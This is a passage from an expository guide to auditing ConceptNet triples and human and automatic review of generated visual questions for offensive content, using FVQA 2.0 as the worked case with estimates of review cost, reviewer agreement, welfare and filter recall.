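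The museum project generally recommends explaining offensive terms instead of removing them, because a catalogue has room for a note and its users may need the old word to find a record. A generated quiz question has no room for a note, so removing the term is usually better.

Source labels then show where the matches came from. Hugging Face's copy of ConceptNet keeps them in the "extra_info" field, which gives the dataset and contributor for each triple. In the example on ConceptNet's *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*, the label for Open Mind Common Sense identifies both the volunteer's account and the activity, which may have allowed free text. An auditor could use these details to compare free-text entries with the rest, or to see whether a few accounts produced most of the matches. This isn't possible with data from the game Verbosity, because all its players appear under the single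 name "verbosity".

Word lists can't find crude remarks that use only ordinary words, so people also need to read a random sample, including triples that no list flagged. It is best to sample each source separately, because otherwise the largest source will fill most of the sample and leave too few triples from a small but troublesome one.

Suppose a builder has selected 200,000 triples and has people read 500 from each of three sources. These counts are invented:

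| Source | Triples selected | Triples read | Inappropriate | Rate | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Mind Common Sense | 120,000 | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 1,200 |
| Wiktionary | 60,000 | 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 240 |
| Verbosity | 20,000 | 500 | 15 | 3.0% | 600 |

An estimated 2,040 triples, or about 1 per cent of the selection, are inappropriate. Dividing the 22 bad triples by the 1,500 read would give 1.5 per cent, which is too high because Verbosity triples are heavily overrepresented among those read. Reading 1,500 triples at ten seconds each would take a little over four hours. The rates are rough because each sample contains so few bad triples, but they are good enough for deciding what to do next. Dropping Verbosity would remove 10 per cent of all triples and about 29 per cent of the inappropriate ones.

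## Generating questions from triples and reviewing them in FVQA 2.0

An audit estimates how many bad triples a builder has selected, but their effect on a dataset depends on how the program turns triples into questions. FVQA 2.0 is a good example because Lin and colleagues published counts for most stages of the work, including how many inappropriate triples their annotators removed.

### How volunteers wrote the original questions

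FVQA 2.0 extends an older dataset, Fact-based Visual Question Answering. In *FVQA*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2016) had 38 volunteers write 5,826 questions by hand about 2,190 photographs. Each volunteer chose something in a photograph, such as a cat, and then saw a list of facts about cats from ConceptNet and two other databases. The volunteer picked one fact and wrote a question that needed both the fact and the photograph to answer. For example, the fact that cats can climb trees led to the question "Which animal in the image is able to climb trees?" for a photograph of a cat and a dog. Each question took about a minute to write, and about 80 per cent of them relied on ConceptNet.

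A person therefore read every triple before it entered the dataset. The instructions asked only for a correct and relevant fact, and the lists may well have included obscene ones. But an obscene fact could get in only if a volunteer chose it and wrote a question about it, which most people wouldn't do. This informal safeguard is missing when a program picks the triples.

Lin and colleagues used a program to generate new questions because the volunteers' choices were repetitive. About 70 per cent of the answers appeared fewer than three times, and systems trained on the data often answered "person", the most common answer, when a question involved an unfamiliar triple. The new questions are adversarial, meaning that they vary the old ones to expose such shortcuts.

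### From one triple to several questions

The template "what is used for ___ in this image?" comes from the question "what is used for storing liquid in this image?", whose triple is (bottle, UsedFor, store liquid). The program replaced "storing liquid", which came from the triple's second term, with a gap.

Two annotators then discarded templates that would not work with another photograph, such as a question about "the object in the lower right". They also removed near-duplicates, leaving 440 templates. The whole job took about an hour.

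Next, the program searches the graph for other triples that match part of the original. It can use some of them to write a new question with the same answer. For example, (bottle, UsedFor, hold water) has the same first term and relation as the original triple, so the answer is still "bottle". The program can also reuse a question with a different answer. In one original example, the question is which object in the image is hollow, and the answer is "tennis ball". Since bowls are also listed as hollow in the graph, the program can use the same question with a photograph of a bowl.

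The program pairs each new question with one of 619 original photographs that also appear in Visual Genome, a collection in which people have labelled the objects in each picture. Among the photographs that contain the right object, it picks the one with the fewest questions so far. This spreads the questions evenly, at an average of about six per photograph.

FVQA 2.0 also limits each template to five questions. The limit seems to apply separately to each kind of variation, because the program generated 3,805 questions from 440 templates, and a combined limit would have allowed at most 2,200.

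### Where offensive content enters

None of these steps checks whether a question is offensive or sexual. The annotators checked the templates before the gaps were filled, so they had little to object to. The program then accepts any triple whose terms match and any photograph that contains the right object. Until someone reads the finished questions, the only protection is whatever cleaning the graph's maintainers have done.

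*Lawyers are Dishonest?* records the ConceptNet triple (lady, UsedFor, f—), where the second term is an obscene verb. The bottle template would turn this triple into the constructed question "what is used for f—ing in this image?", with the answer "lady". The program would then attach a photograph that contains a lady, such as a picture of a woman waiting for a bus.

Lin and colleagues do not report this question. Their program could not generate it from the bottle triple, because it keeps either the original question or the original answer. It would need an original question whose answer is "lady". A looser program that filled each template with any UsedFor triple could generate the question directly.

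The triple alone is degrading, but it is about a word and identifies nobody. Pairing it with a photograph is worse because the question is then about a real woman, who never agreed to appear in it and whose friends or colleagues might recognise her. The question also presents "lady" as the correct answer, so training on it would reward a system for connecting a photograph of a woman with the obscenity. In a test, a system that refused to answer it would lose a mark.

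Pairing a question with a photograph can also cause offense when the triple itself is inoffensive, as with the zoo question beside a photograph of a person. The program chooses photographs based on how rarely it has used them, so which person appears with a question is largely a matter of chance.

A question can also become offensive without any change to its wording. Suppose a volunteer asked "which object in this image smells bad?" about a rubbish bin. If the graph has a triple claiming that some kind of person smells bad, the program can reuse the question with a photograph of such a person. Searching the questions for offensive words would miss this, because the insult is in the answer and the picture.

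The paper's text and its table of statistics disagree about which kind of variation is more common. Both give an average of 1,129 test questions for one kind and 246 for the other, but with the kinds reversed. Knowing which is correct would help reviewers decide whether to look harder at the questions or at the answers.

### What the annotators removed

After generation, two volunteers from the research group checked the questions. Lin and colleagues give these counts:

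| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Templates kept | 440 |
| Questions generated | 3,805 |
| Counter-intuitive triples removed | 432 |
| Questions kept | 2,820 |
| New triples behind the kept questions | 1,671 |
| Inappropriate triples removed, according to the ethics statement | About 200 |

The volunteers worked independently, and a question was kept only if they agreed on it. They corrected grammatical errors that would seriously mislead a reader but left smaller ones, such as "is used for carry people". They also removed the few questions that might contain private information about someone.

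Lin and colleagues do not say whether the 432 counter-intuitive triples include all, some, or none of the 200 inappropriate ones. "Counter-intuitive" suggests facts that are false or odd, and an obscene triple can be neither. They define "inappropriate" only as "sexual, offensive, and other", and do not report how often the two volunteers agreed before they settled on a decision. Stricter reviewers might have removed 400 triples from the same questions, so the figure of 200 is hard to compare with those for other datasets.

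Even so, 200 inappropriate triples is a lot. If the program used only the 1,671 kept triples and the 432 removed ones, the total was 2,103, and nearly one in ten was inappropriate. For comparison, the classifiers in *Lawyers are Dishonest?* gave a positive or negative label to fewer than one in twenty of the ConceptNet triples about groups of people, and many of those were harmless.

The published counts fit several possible explanations for the high share. The volunteers may have interpreted "inappropriate" broadly. The program may have drawn many triples about people, which are an obvious place for crude jokes, since "person" was the most common answer in the original dataset. Or the 200 may have come from a larger pool than the 2,103, for instance if the volunteers also looked at triples for the training examples.

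### How many questions 200 bad triples would make

The ethics statement counts triples, but users see the questions generated from them, and one triple can produce several. The paper does not estimate the corresponding number of questions, though its other counts allow a rough calculation.

The 2,820 kept questions came from 1,671 new triples, or about 1.7 questions per triple. The program generated 985 questions that the volunteers did not keep. If these all came from the 432 counter-intuitive triples, each of those produced about 2.3 questions. At these two rates:

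200 × 1.7 ≈ 340 questions

200 × 2.3 ≈ 460 questions

So the inappropriate triples would account for roughly 340 to 460 of the 3,805 generated questions, or 9 to 12 per cent. Without the review, users would have seen these questions.

The estimate assumes that all 200 triples produced questions in this batch, and that inappropriate triples produced about as many questions as others. The higher rate also assumes that the volunteers discarded questions only because of bad triples, but some of those questions probably had the wrong photograph or garbled wording. If the 200 triples are separate from the 432, the 985 discarded questions came from 632 triples, which lowers the rate to about 1.6 per triple and the estimate to about 310.

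The assumption about productivity may make the estimate too low, because a triple about a common term fits more templates than one about a rare term. Suppose 30 of the original questions have the answer "person" and use the relation CapableOf. One insulting triple about what a person is capable of could then fill all 30 templates, each time with a photograph of a different person. The limit of five questions per template doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't restrict how many templates one triple can fill. Dataset builders could contain the damage from a missed triple by also limiting the number of questions per triple.

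The calculation also affects how to read the paper's figure of around 75 per cent correct questions, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that their rules work well. If 340 to 460 of the 985 discarded questions were inappropriate, then between a third and a half of the discards involved indecent content, and better rules for grammar and for matching photographs would not have prevented them.

### Whether anyone reviewed the training examples

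The counts so far cover the questions that Lin and colleagues reviewed for their test set. They also generated questions for training, to find out whether systems trained on such variations would handle them better. It is much less clear whether anyone reviewed the training questions.

The paper's wording suggests that nobody read the training examples one by one. Lin and colleagues call them "slightly noisy but auto-generated" and say the method works "without human annotations". They describe only the test set as human-verified. They also say they obtained the training examples "semi-automatically", but the human part may have been just the hour spent on the templates.

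The split sizes support this reading. Lin and colleagues test each system on five splits of the data, each using about half of the photographs for training and half for testing. On average, 1,376 of the 2,820 reviewed questions are on the test side, which leaves 1,444 for training. The training side has 2,262 generated examples on average, so at least 818 of them, or 36 per cent, must have come from outside the reviewed pool.

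Adding back the questions that the volunteers rejected probably wouldn't fill the gap. If about half of the 3,805 generated questions came from training-side templates, that makes roughly 1,900, still fewer than 2,262. The program therefore probably generated additional training questions that the volunteers didn't see.

Lin and colleagues may have kept a list of the triples that the volunteers removed and blocked them from the training examples too, though the paper does not mention this. Doing so would have taken very little work and caught every repeat of a known bad triple, but not bad triples that appeared only in training. If nobody took such a precaution and the training examples resembled the unreviewed test questions, each split would have about 200 to 270 inappropriate examples.

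Later sources do not settle whether the training examples were reviewed. The README of LinWeizheDragon's code repository, *Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering with Fine-grained Late-interaction Multi-modal Retrieval*, announces the release of FVQA 2.0 on 1 May 2023 and directs readers to an older branch for the FVQA code, but does not mention such a review. In the abstract of his 2024 doctoral thesis, *Augmenting Multi-modal Question Answering Systems with Retrieval Methods*, Lin calls the FVQA 2.0 samples "semi-automatically annotated", which could describe only the test questions or the training examples as well. *From Image to Language* (2023), a survey, summarizes the work in one sentence about imbalance and robustness.

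Test accuracy doesn't reveal offensive or sexual content either, because an answer counts as correct if it matches the stored one, whatever the question was about. Training on the examples raised one small system's accuracy on the adversarial questions from 50 to 74 per cent, and three others gained between 8 and 11 percentage points. A builder who looked only at these gains would have no reason to review the examples.

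Anyone training on the generated examples should therefore treat them as unreviewed. If each question and its photograph took 20 seconds, one person could read the 2,262 examples for one split in about 13 hours. Lin and colleagues estimate that building them from scratch would have taken hundreds of hours, so automation would still save most of that time.

### Reviewing triples before generation or questions after it

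The volunteers removed bad material after the program had generated the questions. A dataset builder could also review the triples before generating questions, which would find different problems.

Reviewing triples is quicker because there are fewer of them and they are short. Reading all of the roughly 220,000 triples available for FVQA would still be impractical, since it would take about 610 hours at ten seconds each. But the program can first list the triples it will use, and people can read only those. If they remove some, the program may replace them with others, and someone has to check those too.

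Removing a triple at this stage also keeps all of its questions out of both the training and test sets. This is particularly useful for datasets like FVQA, which supply the triple along with each question. Some of the systems that Lin and colleagues tested also search a collection of triples, written out as short sentences, to help answer each question. If a builder deletes an obscene question but leaves its triple in that collection, a system can still retrieve the triple.

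The drawback is that a triple gives a reviewer little context. For *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, crowd workers labelled 3,000 items from ConceptNet as prejudiced, favourable or neutral towards a group. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.38, compared with 0.50 for the full sentences in GenericsKB. The two collections differ in content as well as form, so this is weak evidence that short triples are harder to judge. Reviewers would probably agree more about obscene words than about prejudice.

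Only someone who sees the finished example can catch an insulting match between question and photograph, or a phrase that takes on a double meaning in its template. This is also true of labelling errors, such as when an annotator has mistaken a woman for a man.

Reviewers of finished questions also need to read every accepted answer, not just the first. About 11 per cent of the questions in FVQA 2.0 have more than one, because several objects in the photograph fit. The question "What is used for carrying loads in this image?" is inoffensive if the only accepted answer is "donkey", but offensive if the list also includes "woman".

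The cost of doing both is lower than it may seem. The following calculation uses FVQA 2.0's numbers, with an assumed ten seconds per triple and 20 seconds per question:

| Review | Items to read | Hours per reader |
|---|---|---|
| Triples only | 2,103 triples | 5.8 |
| Questions only | 3,805 questions | 21.1 |
| Triples, then the remaining questions | 2,103 triples and 2,820 questions | 21.5 |

At best, reading the triples first adds less than half an hour overall, because people don't have to read 985 bad questions later. Reading the triples probably wouldn't catch all of them, because some faults show only in the photograph. Even if it removed only half of them, doing both reviews would take about 24 hours. Early review saves more time when each triple produces more questions. At 20 questions per triple, removing 200 bad triples would spare each reader 4,000 questions, or about 22 hours.

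A builder who can do only one review should choose between reading the triples and reading the finished examples based on what the questions are about. Reading the triples would catch most problems in text questions about tools and furniture. If the questions come with photographs of people, reading the finished examples is safer, because the worst cases may come from triples that looked harmless.

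A reviewer who finds a bad finished question should record whether the triple, the template or the photograph is at fault. If the triple is bad, all of its questions need to be deleted, including any in the training set. A bad template, such as one that calls people "objects", needs to be reworded or restricted to things. If only the photograph is at fault, the question can stay with a different picture. Simply deleting the question would leave the bad triple's other questions in place, and a tired or hurried reviewer might not recognise the next one.

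## Setting up the human review

Dataset builders should decide on the review procedure before anyone starts reading, and then publish it so that others can judge how strict the review was. That is hard to judge for FVQA 2.0. Accounts of two other reviews are useful models.

### How ImageNet and Oogiri-GO were reviewed

*Towards Fairer Datasets* had twelve graduate students review the 2,832 ImageNet categories that describe people, all of them from the expert-built WordNet. The instructions distinguished "offensive" categories, such as slurs and profanity, from "sensitive" ones, such as "Russian", "Christian", "woman" and "thief", which could offend someone if a program applied them wrongly. Earlier researchers had rated offensive words on scales of up to 10 points, but the ImageNet team combined both kinds under a single "unsafe" flag.

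The students flagged 1,593 categories, or 56 per cent. This high share is due as much to the instructions as to the content of WordNet. The students had to flag a category if they could think of any reason not to include it. Their spreadsheet also marked every category "offensive" by default, so any category a student skipped would stay flagged. This caution makes sense for ImageNet, where a program may attach the category to a photograph of a stranger. "Orphan" was flagged, for example, yet few people would object to a text question about orphans. A builder who copied these criteria for a text-only dataset would lose a lot of harmless material about nationalities and religions.

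Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Think Outside the Box*, describe a review in several stages. They collected jokes from Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players write funny responses to a picture or a line of text. A language model screened more than 200,000 examples in English, Chinese and Japanese, leaving about 160,000. People then checked these in two rounds, leaving just over 130,000. The researchers added the human checks to catch subtle metaphors that the model had missed, and used different people in the second round to reduce the effect of any one person's judgement.

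The manual rounds removed nearly a fifth of what the model had passed. Zhong and colleagues don't give separate counts for the two rounds, so it is unclear how much the second one removed. A second round can catch what the first reviewers missed, but if the new reviewers see only what is left, they can't restore a harmless joke that the first reviewers removed.

### What reviewers see and which criteria they apply

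Reviewers need enough context to know what an item means. The ImageNet instructions required students to read every definition, because "lightweight" can mean an insignificant person or a wrestler in a weight class, and only the first meaning is unsafe. Reviewers of triples need the whole triple and its source, and reviewers of finished questions need the photograph and every accepted answer.

For questions with photographs, it helps to ask reviewers for one verdict on the text alone and another after they see the photograph. If the verdict changes, the problem is the pairing of text and photograph, and the triple can stay. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) used a similar display in *Whose View of Safety?* to protect raters of computer-generated images, who saw only the text prompt until they chose to view the image or skip it.

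Reviewers can give their own opinion or apply written rules, two approaches that *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) contrasts. Opinions are useful for learning how different people react. Removal decisions need written rules, because without them the builder can't explain a removal or treat the next batch the same way. The rules should name the intended users, give examples of sexual content, insults and stereotypes, and cover what to do when in doubt. They should also require reviewers to mark plain falsehoods separately.

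People will still read the rules differently. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used templates to make safety-training examples and asked speakers of 11 languages to check the labels on 440 items. Most disputes were about items labelled harmless, partly because some reviewers thought a fictional or softened scenario was still harmful in intent. A short pilot can reveal such differences early. In *Directed Social Regard* (2026), annotators and researchers met to discuss difficult examples and refine the definitions.

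A stricter option is an entrance test, like the one in *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), where annotators had to score 95 per cent on 100 items before they could start. But those annotators were classifying research papers, and most questions in that task have a right answer. A test for offensiveness should contain only clear cases, or it will select people who share the builder's opinions.

### One flag or a scale

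A single "unsafe" flag is quick to apply and matches the decision to keep or remove an item. It also avoids disagreements that don't affect that decision. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. Workers disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the training posts. In the test set, 405 of the 950 disputed posts had only "hateful" and "offensive" labels, so workers would have agreed on those posts if they had used a single "unsafe" flag.

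Muhumuza and colleagues themselves recommend a scale, perhaps from 1 to 5. They expect it to reduce disagreement but haven't tested it. Participants in *Queering the Audits* (2026), a workshop study of how AI harms queer communities, also objected to harmful-or-not labels because they oversimplify material whose meaning depends on culture. They warned that moderation systems remove harmless queer content when annotators mislabel it as toxic. A common-sense dataset could lose its ordinary facts about gay people in the same way.

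For a dataset with one audience, a keep-or-remove decision with an "unsure" option and a reason from a fixed list is a good compromise. A rating scale is worth the extra effort if the builder plans versions for several audiences, because a children's version can then use a stricter cut-off without a new review.

### How often reviewers agree

Agreement can be hard to reach. The crowd workers who labelled ConceptNet triples for *Lawyers are Dishonest?* had a kappa of 0.38, a little over a third of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. The main text reports 3,000 labelled items, but the appendix describes three workers rating 1,000, so the 3,000 are probably labels and not separate triples.

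If the workers used the three labels (favourable, prejudiced and neutral) equally often, two of them would have agreed on about 59 per cent of the triples, compared with 33 per cent by chance, so replacing one worker with another would have changed about four labels in ten.

The effect on removals is easier to see with an invented example. Suppose two reviewers each flag 100 of the same 1,000 triples, with a kappa of 0.38:

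| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 44 | 56 |
| First reviewer passes | 56 | 844 |

The reviewers agree on 888 triples, but the second reviewer confirms fewer than half of the first one's removals and flags 56 triples that the first kept. If only one person reviews the dataset, much of the removal list will depend on who that person is.

This may be too pessimistic for obscene words, which are probably easier to agree on than prejudice. The type of triple also seems to matter. In the same study, workers reached a kappa of 0.64 on triples that the COMET model generated for CapableOf, Causes and HasProperty. Triples with those relations state a definite claim about a group, whereas the reader has to guess what a RelatedTo triple means.

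Agreement between reviewers varies widely in other studies. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three fluent or native speakers judge each of nearly 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages. Kappa for whether a comment might be toxic ranged from 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish, and experts did not consistently agree with each other more than students did. Rastogi and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.24, but they deliberately chose images that earlier raters had disagreed about. In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025), the two authors who labelled comments reached 0.87. Two people who work closely together may share the same views, so a high kappa between them doesn't mean that others would agree.

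Much of the disagreement has causes other than carelessness. HateXplain's workers highlighted the words behind their decisions, and among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, 73 per cent had highlighted substantially overlapping words. Schouten and colleagues had annotators go back over their disagreements on 47 English comments. Some were slips, but in many cases the answers were compatible or rested on different reasonable readings. Better instructions can reduce the slips but will do less about differences in belief and identity, which can shape what people find offensive, according to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026).

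### How many reviewers, and who settles disputes

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, explain how to predict the benefit of more reviewers with the Spearman–Brown formula. If r is the reliability of one person's ratings and the builder averages the ratings of k people, then:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When they had people rate how similar pairs of words were, the reliability was 0.57 for one rating and 0.94 for the average of 13. Starting from 0.38, the formula predicts:

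| People per item | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.86 |

This is only a rough guide, because the formula is for averages of numerical ratings. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes on yes-or-no labels. A builder with enough pilot data can instead use the method in *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023), which involves repeatedly drawing smaller groups of raters at random to find the size at which agreement stabilizes.

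Most builders can't afford ten readers per item. A sensible minimum is two readers for every item and a third for the items they disagree on. In the example above, the third reader would read only 112 of the 1,000 triples, but wouldn't catch bad triples that both of the first two passed.

The rule for settling disputes matters as much as the number of reviewers. In the example, two reviewers remove 44 triples if both must flag a triple, and 156 if one flag is enough. The second rule is better for a dataset with triples to spare, and it resembles the practice for FVQA 2.0, where a question stayed only if both volunteers agreed on it. It also removes some harmless material, which a third reviewer can restore. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, the third reviewer always came from outside the original pair. Small teams often settle disputes by discussion, but the more senior or stubborn person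 may win.

Majority voting is most likely to miss insults aimed at a minority. If only one of three reviewers recognises the insult, the other two will outvote that person. One remedy is to let a single reviewer remove an item as a slur or stereotype, unless another reviewer gives a written reason to reverse the decision.

### What to record about each removal

A removal record should let someone else understand the decision and find related items. This invented entry would be enough for most projects:

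| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Triple 48213 (text in a restricted file) |
| First reviewer | Remove, stereotype |
| Second reviewer | Keep, unsure |
| Third reviewer | Remove |
| Where the fault lies | Triple |
| Questions deleted | 4 |
| Version of the criteria | 2 |

Using the identifier keeps the offensive text out of public documents. The ImageNet team likewise listed offensive categories by number. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) is a good model for recording the reason. Its annotators had to choose a main category for each harmful video and could add a second.

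The original verdicts need to be kept after a dispute is settled, because agreement can't be calculated without them. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), a collection of labelled song lyrics, kept each annotator's records, including ratings of severity and uncertainty. Its four annotators all labelled the same 158 of the 2,396 segments to measure agreement, which is much less work than having everyone read everything. The verdicts also show which items a program is likely to get wrong. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) cites F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, of about 0.91 for classifiers on tweets that five people judged unanimously and 0.62 on tweets that split them three to two.

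### Five hard cases

The triples and questions below are invented, and the recommended decisions assume a general adult audience.

A triple containing an anatomical term, such as (breast, PartOf, body), should stay in a text dataset because it is an ordinary fact in neutral words. Reviewers should remove it if the program would use it to ask about the body of a real person in a photograph. A complete ban on anatomical terms would remove entries about chicken breasts and breast cancer. The argument for one is that reviewers would find the rule easier to apply and a dataset about everyday objects would lose little.

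Reviewers should remove a slur even if its dictionary definition is accurate, because without the dictionary's warning the question would present it as ordinary vocabulary. The best argument for keeping slurs is that systems such as moderation tools need them in their data to recognise them. A builder who needs slurs for that purpose can keep them in a separate, clearly labelled file.

Reviewers should keep an unpleasant but true fact, such as (cancer, Causes, death), even though it might distress a bereaved user. The ImageNet students had to flag words with negative connotations, but they were judging labels for people. "Thief" is insulting as a label on someone's photograph but harmless in a question about what a lock is for.

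Stereotypes in polite words are harder to review. (Woman, CapableOf, cook dinner) is true and polite, but a dataset with many such triples about women and few about men will give a skewed picture. One test is to replace the group with "person". If the fact is just as true, the builder can use the general version without losing anything. If the fact follows from what the group is, as in (judge, CapableOf, sentence a criminal), it should stay. However, reviewers would be removing true statements because of what the rest of the graph contains, and they are unlikely to do so consistently. Schouten and colleagues found an average agreement (kappa) of just 0.03 on their question about stereotypes, although they had only 19 to 62 comments per language. Counting such triples across the whole dataset may work better than judging them one at a time.

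The last case is harmless text that becomes offensive beside a photograph, such as "Which animal in this image is dangerous?" with a picture of a man feeding pigeons. The reviewer should reject the pairing and look for another photograph. Deleting the question instead is reasonable for an isolated case, since it takes less work than finding and reviewing a new photograph.

### What reviewers tend to catch and miss

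People are fairly good at spotting explicit material. Rastogi and colleagues compared the majority verdicts of raters trained in safety policy with those of a larger, more varied group. The trained raters missed relatively few of the sexually explicit and violent images that the larger group considered harmful, but they missed many of the biased ones. Obscene words and crude jokes in generated questions should also be easy to catch, though the study tested only images.

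Reviewers are less likely to notice stereotypes they share. When the same researchers simulated five-person panels, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 biased images that panels drawn from everyone else would probably have passed. That is about 5 to 6 per cent of the 450 images in that category, so a mixed group of reviewers should find noticeably more biased images.

There is little direct evidence on slang, but people seem to treat unfamiliar words differently. In another part of the ImageNet work, crowd workers rated how easily a word brought a picture to mind. They gave "cotter", a Scottish peasant, 1.70 out of 5 and "peasant" 3.36, even though they could see the definitions. A reviewer may similarly pass an insult they don't recognise. The instructions should tell reviewers to look up unfamiliar words or mark them "unsure".

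Text in other languages needs reviewers who speak them fluently. Zhong and colleagues' reviewers used translation software, which can hide double meanings as well as slurs. Even fluent speakers may know different slang if they come from different countries, as the three Arabic annotators for *ToxiREX* did (Morocco, Egypt and Jordan). People are probably better than programs at finding veiled meanings, judging by what the manual rounds removed from the Oogiri data, but the researchers say only that they reduced such content.

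Tired or hurried reviewers also make mistakes. Some of ImageNet's original annotators accepted pictures of ancient artefacts for the category "ancient", which refers to people, because they hadn't read the definition. In *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 80 people each moderated 100 comments in a simulated task, and every group's accuracy was between 75 and 80 per cent. Neither result shows how quickly accuracy falls as people tire, so builders should check their own reviewers by mixing in a few items with known answers.

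### Reviewers' welfare

*Locating Risk* (2025) lists burnout, secondary trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder among the documented effects of content work. Reviewing common-sense questions should be much less distressing, because most of them are harmless and the job may take only a few days. But reviewers may not expect obscenities in a dataset about everyday objects, so they need a warning before they agree to take part.

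*How I Aligned Your Model* provides a good minimum: a content warning, a limit on each session, the right to skip items or stop, and details of counselling services. The right to stop means less if the reviewer is a student supervised by the person building the dataset. Research teams often recruit people they know, as the ImageNet team did. The annotators for the TikTok study were graduate students who were the authors' colleagues, and each worked unpaid for about five days.

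Pay varies widely. Workers earned about $11 an hour for *Lawyers are Dishonest?* and $15 for *Directed Social Regard*. Rastogi and colleagues paid $22.50 for an average of 37 minutes of work, or about $36 an hour. At $15 an hour and 20 seconds per question, two people could each read all 3,805 questions generated for FVQA 2.0 for a total of about $630, so using unpaid reviewers saves very little money.

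*STEMTOX* (2025), a study of toxic memes, limited annotators to 50 samples a day and held daily 15-minute well-being sessions. At 50 questions a day, one person would need 76 working days to review FVQA 2.0. A daily limit of 50 inappropriate questions would be more practical. If one question in ten is inappropriate, a reviewer would reach that limit after about 500 questions, or just under three hours of reading, and could finish in eight days. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends sharing difficult material across a team so that it doesn't all fall on a few people.

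Softening the text doesn't seem to help much. Park and colleagues hid the targets of hateful comments and paraphrased the offensive parts, but participants were no less tired or upset than those who saw the originals. They also rated the comments as less severe, which is a drawback if the builder uses a severity scale. The paper also reviews earlier studies in which blurring images made moderators feel better without hurting their accuracy. Blurring is of limited use here, because the photographs are usually ordinary and a reviewer has to see them to spot an insulting pairing.

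Reviewers from the groups that the insults target may recognise more of them, but are also harmed more by reading them. Participants in *Queering the Audits* warned that queer annotators face concentrated exposure to hatred of people like themselves. Muhumuza and colleagues want people from these communities to take part, but only if they opt in and get clear warnings, proper pay and mental-health support. A builder can let reviewers choose which categories they read, so that a gay reviewer can help with the criteria and disputed cases without reading every homophobic triple in the graph.

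## Adding automatic filters

When a dataset draws on hundreds of thousands of triples, people can't read them all, so the builder needs a program to narrow down what reviewers read. Any filter will miss some inappropriate items and flag some harmless ones. Its recall is the share of inappropriate items it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

### How filters decide

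The simplest filter is a word list. A program compares each item with a list of obscenities, slurs or other unwanted terms and flags any match, much as ConceptNet's own blocklist excludes listed links. Reviewers can easily see why the program flagged an item and correct the list. But the program ignores context, and its matching rule can also cause errors. Searching for listed words inside longer ones will flag "cockpit", while accepting only exact matches will miss deliberate misspellings.

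A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. It gives each new item a score, and the builder chooses the threshold for flagging. A lower threshold catches more inappropriate items but also flags more harmless ones. If a group's name appears mostly in abusive training examples, the classifier may treat the name itself as a sign of abuse.

A language model can apply a policy written in ordinary English. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, gave a small model a definition of toxic language for discussions among programmers. The model distinguished hostility towards people from harsh criticism of software, which a word list can't do. A dataset builder could likewise give a model the same written rules as the human reviewers. Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are language models trained for moderation.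 They are convenient, but their categories of harm are meant mainly for conversations with chatbots and may not match the builder's.

An example of current practice is *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, October 2026), which needed thousands of test sentences. Wu and Khosla screened text from public datasets with Llama Guard 4 and removed whatever it flagged. For new sentences, they instructed one language model to avoid offensive and sexual content and had a second model audit the output. They also checked ten examples of each of the five main types by hand. They acknowledge in their ethics statement that some offensive content may remain. Their published counts of rejected sentences don't separate offensive content from faults such as repetitive wording, so it is unclear how much offensive content the audit caught.

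### Results on ConceptNet

*Lawyers are Dishonest?* compares three filters on ConceptNet triples, using the crowd workers' labels as the standard. The first is a keyword list taken from two existing collections of words grouped by theme. The other two are the sentiment and regard classifiers from the audit. The sentiment classifier is rule-based and closer to a word list than the regard classifier is. The last two columns below convert the published recall and precision for prejudice into counts for every 100 prejudiced triples.

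| Filter | Recall | Precision | Prejudiced triples found | Other triples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.105 | 0.470 | About 10 | About 12 |
| Sentiment classifier | 0.264 | 0.531 | About 26 | About 23 |
| Regard classifier | 0.698 | 0.342 | About 70 | About 134 |

The regard classifier is the best of the three filters if people will check the triples it flags. It misses 30 of the 100 prejudiced triples, but it finds nearly seven times as many as the keyword list. Reading all 204 flagged triples would take about 34 minutes at ten seconds each. The classifier would be a poor choice for automatic deletion, because it would remove almost two harmless triples for every prejudiced one.

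These tools are old, and the study dates from 2021. The keyword list contained words that suggest bias rather than obscenities. A good list of obscenities should find most triples that contain one, so the recall of 0.105 is weak evidence of how well word lists work on crude language. The workers often disagreed with each other, so some of the filters' apparent errors are probably cases on which people differ.

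Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is a bad way to choose a filter, because when most triples are neutral, a filter can be highly accurate while flagging very little. In the study, the sentiment classifier matched the workers' labels on 83.1 per cent of the ConceptNet triples but missed about three-quarters of the prejudiced ones.

### Why short triples are difficult

All three filters had lower recall on ConceptNet's triples than on the full sentences in GenericsKB. Recall fell from 0.276 to 0.105 for the keyword list, from 0.432 to 0.264 for the sentiment classifier and from 0.809 to 0.698 for the regard classifier. The triples' shorter length probably contributes to the drop, but it may not explain all of it because the two collections also differ in content.

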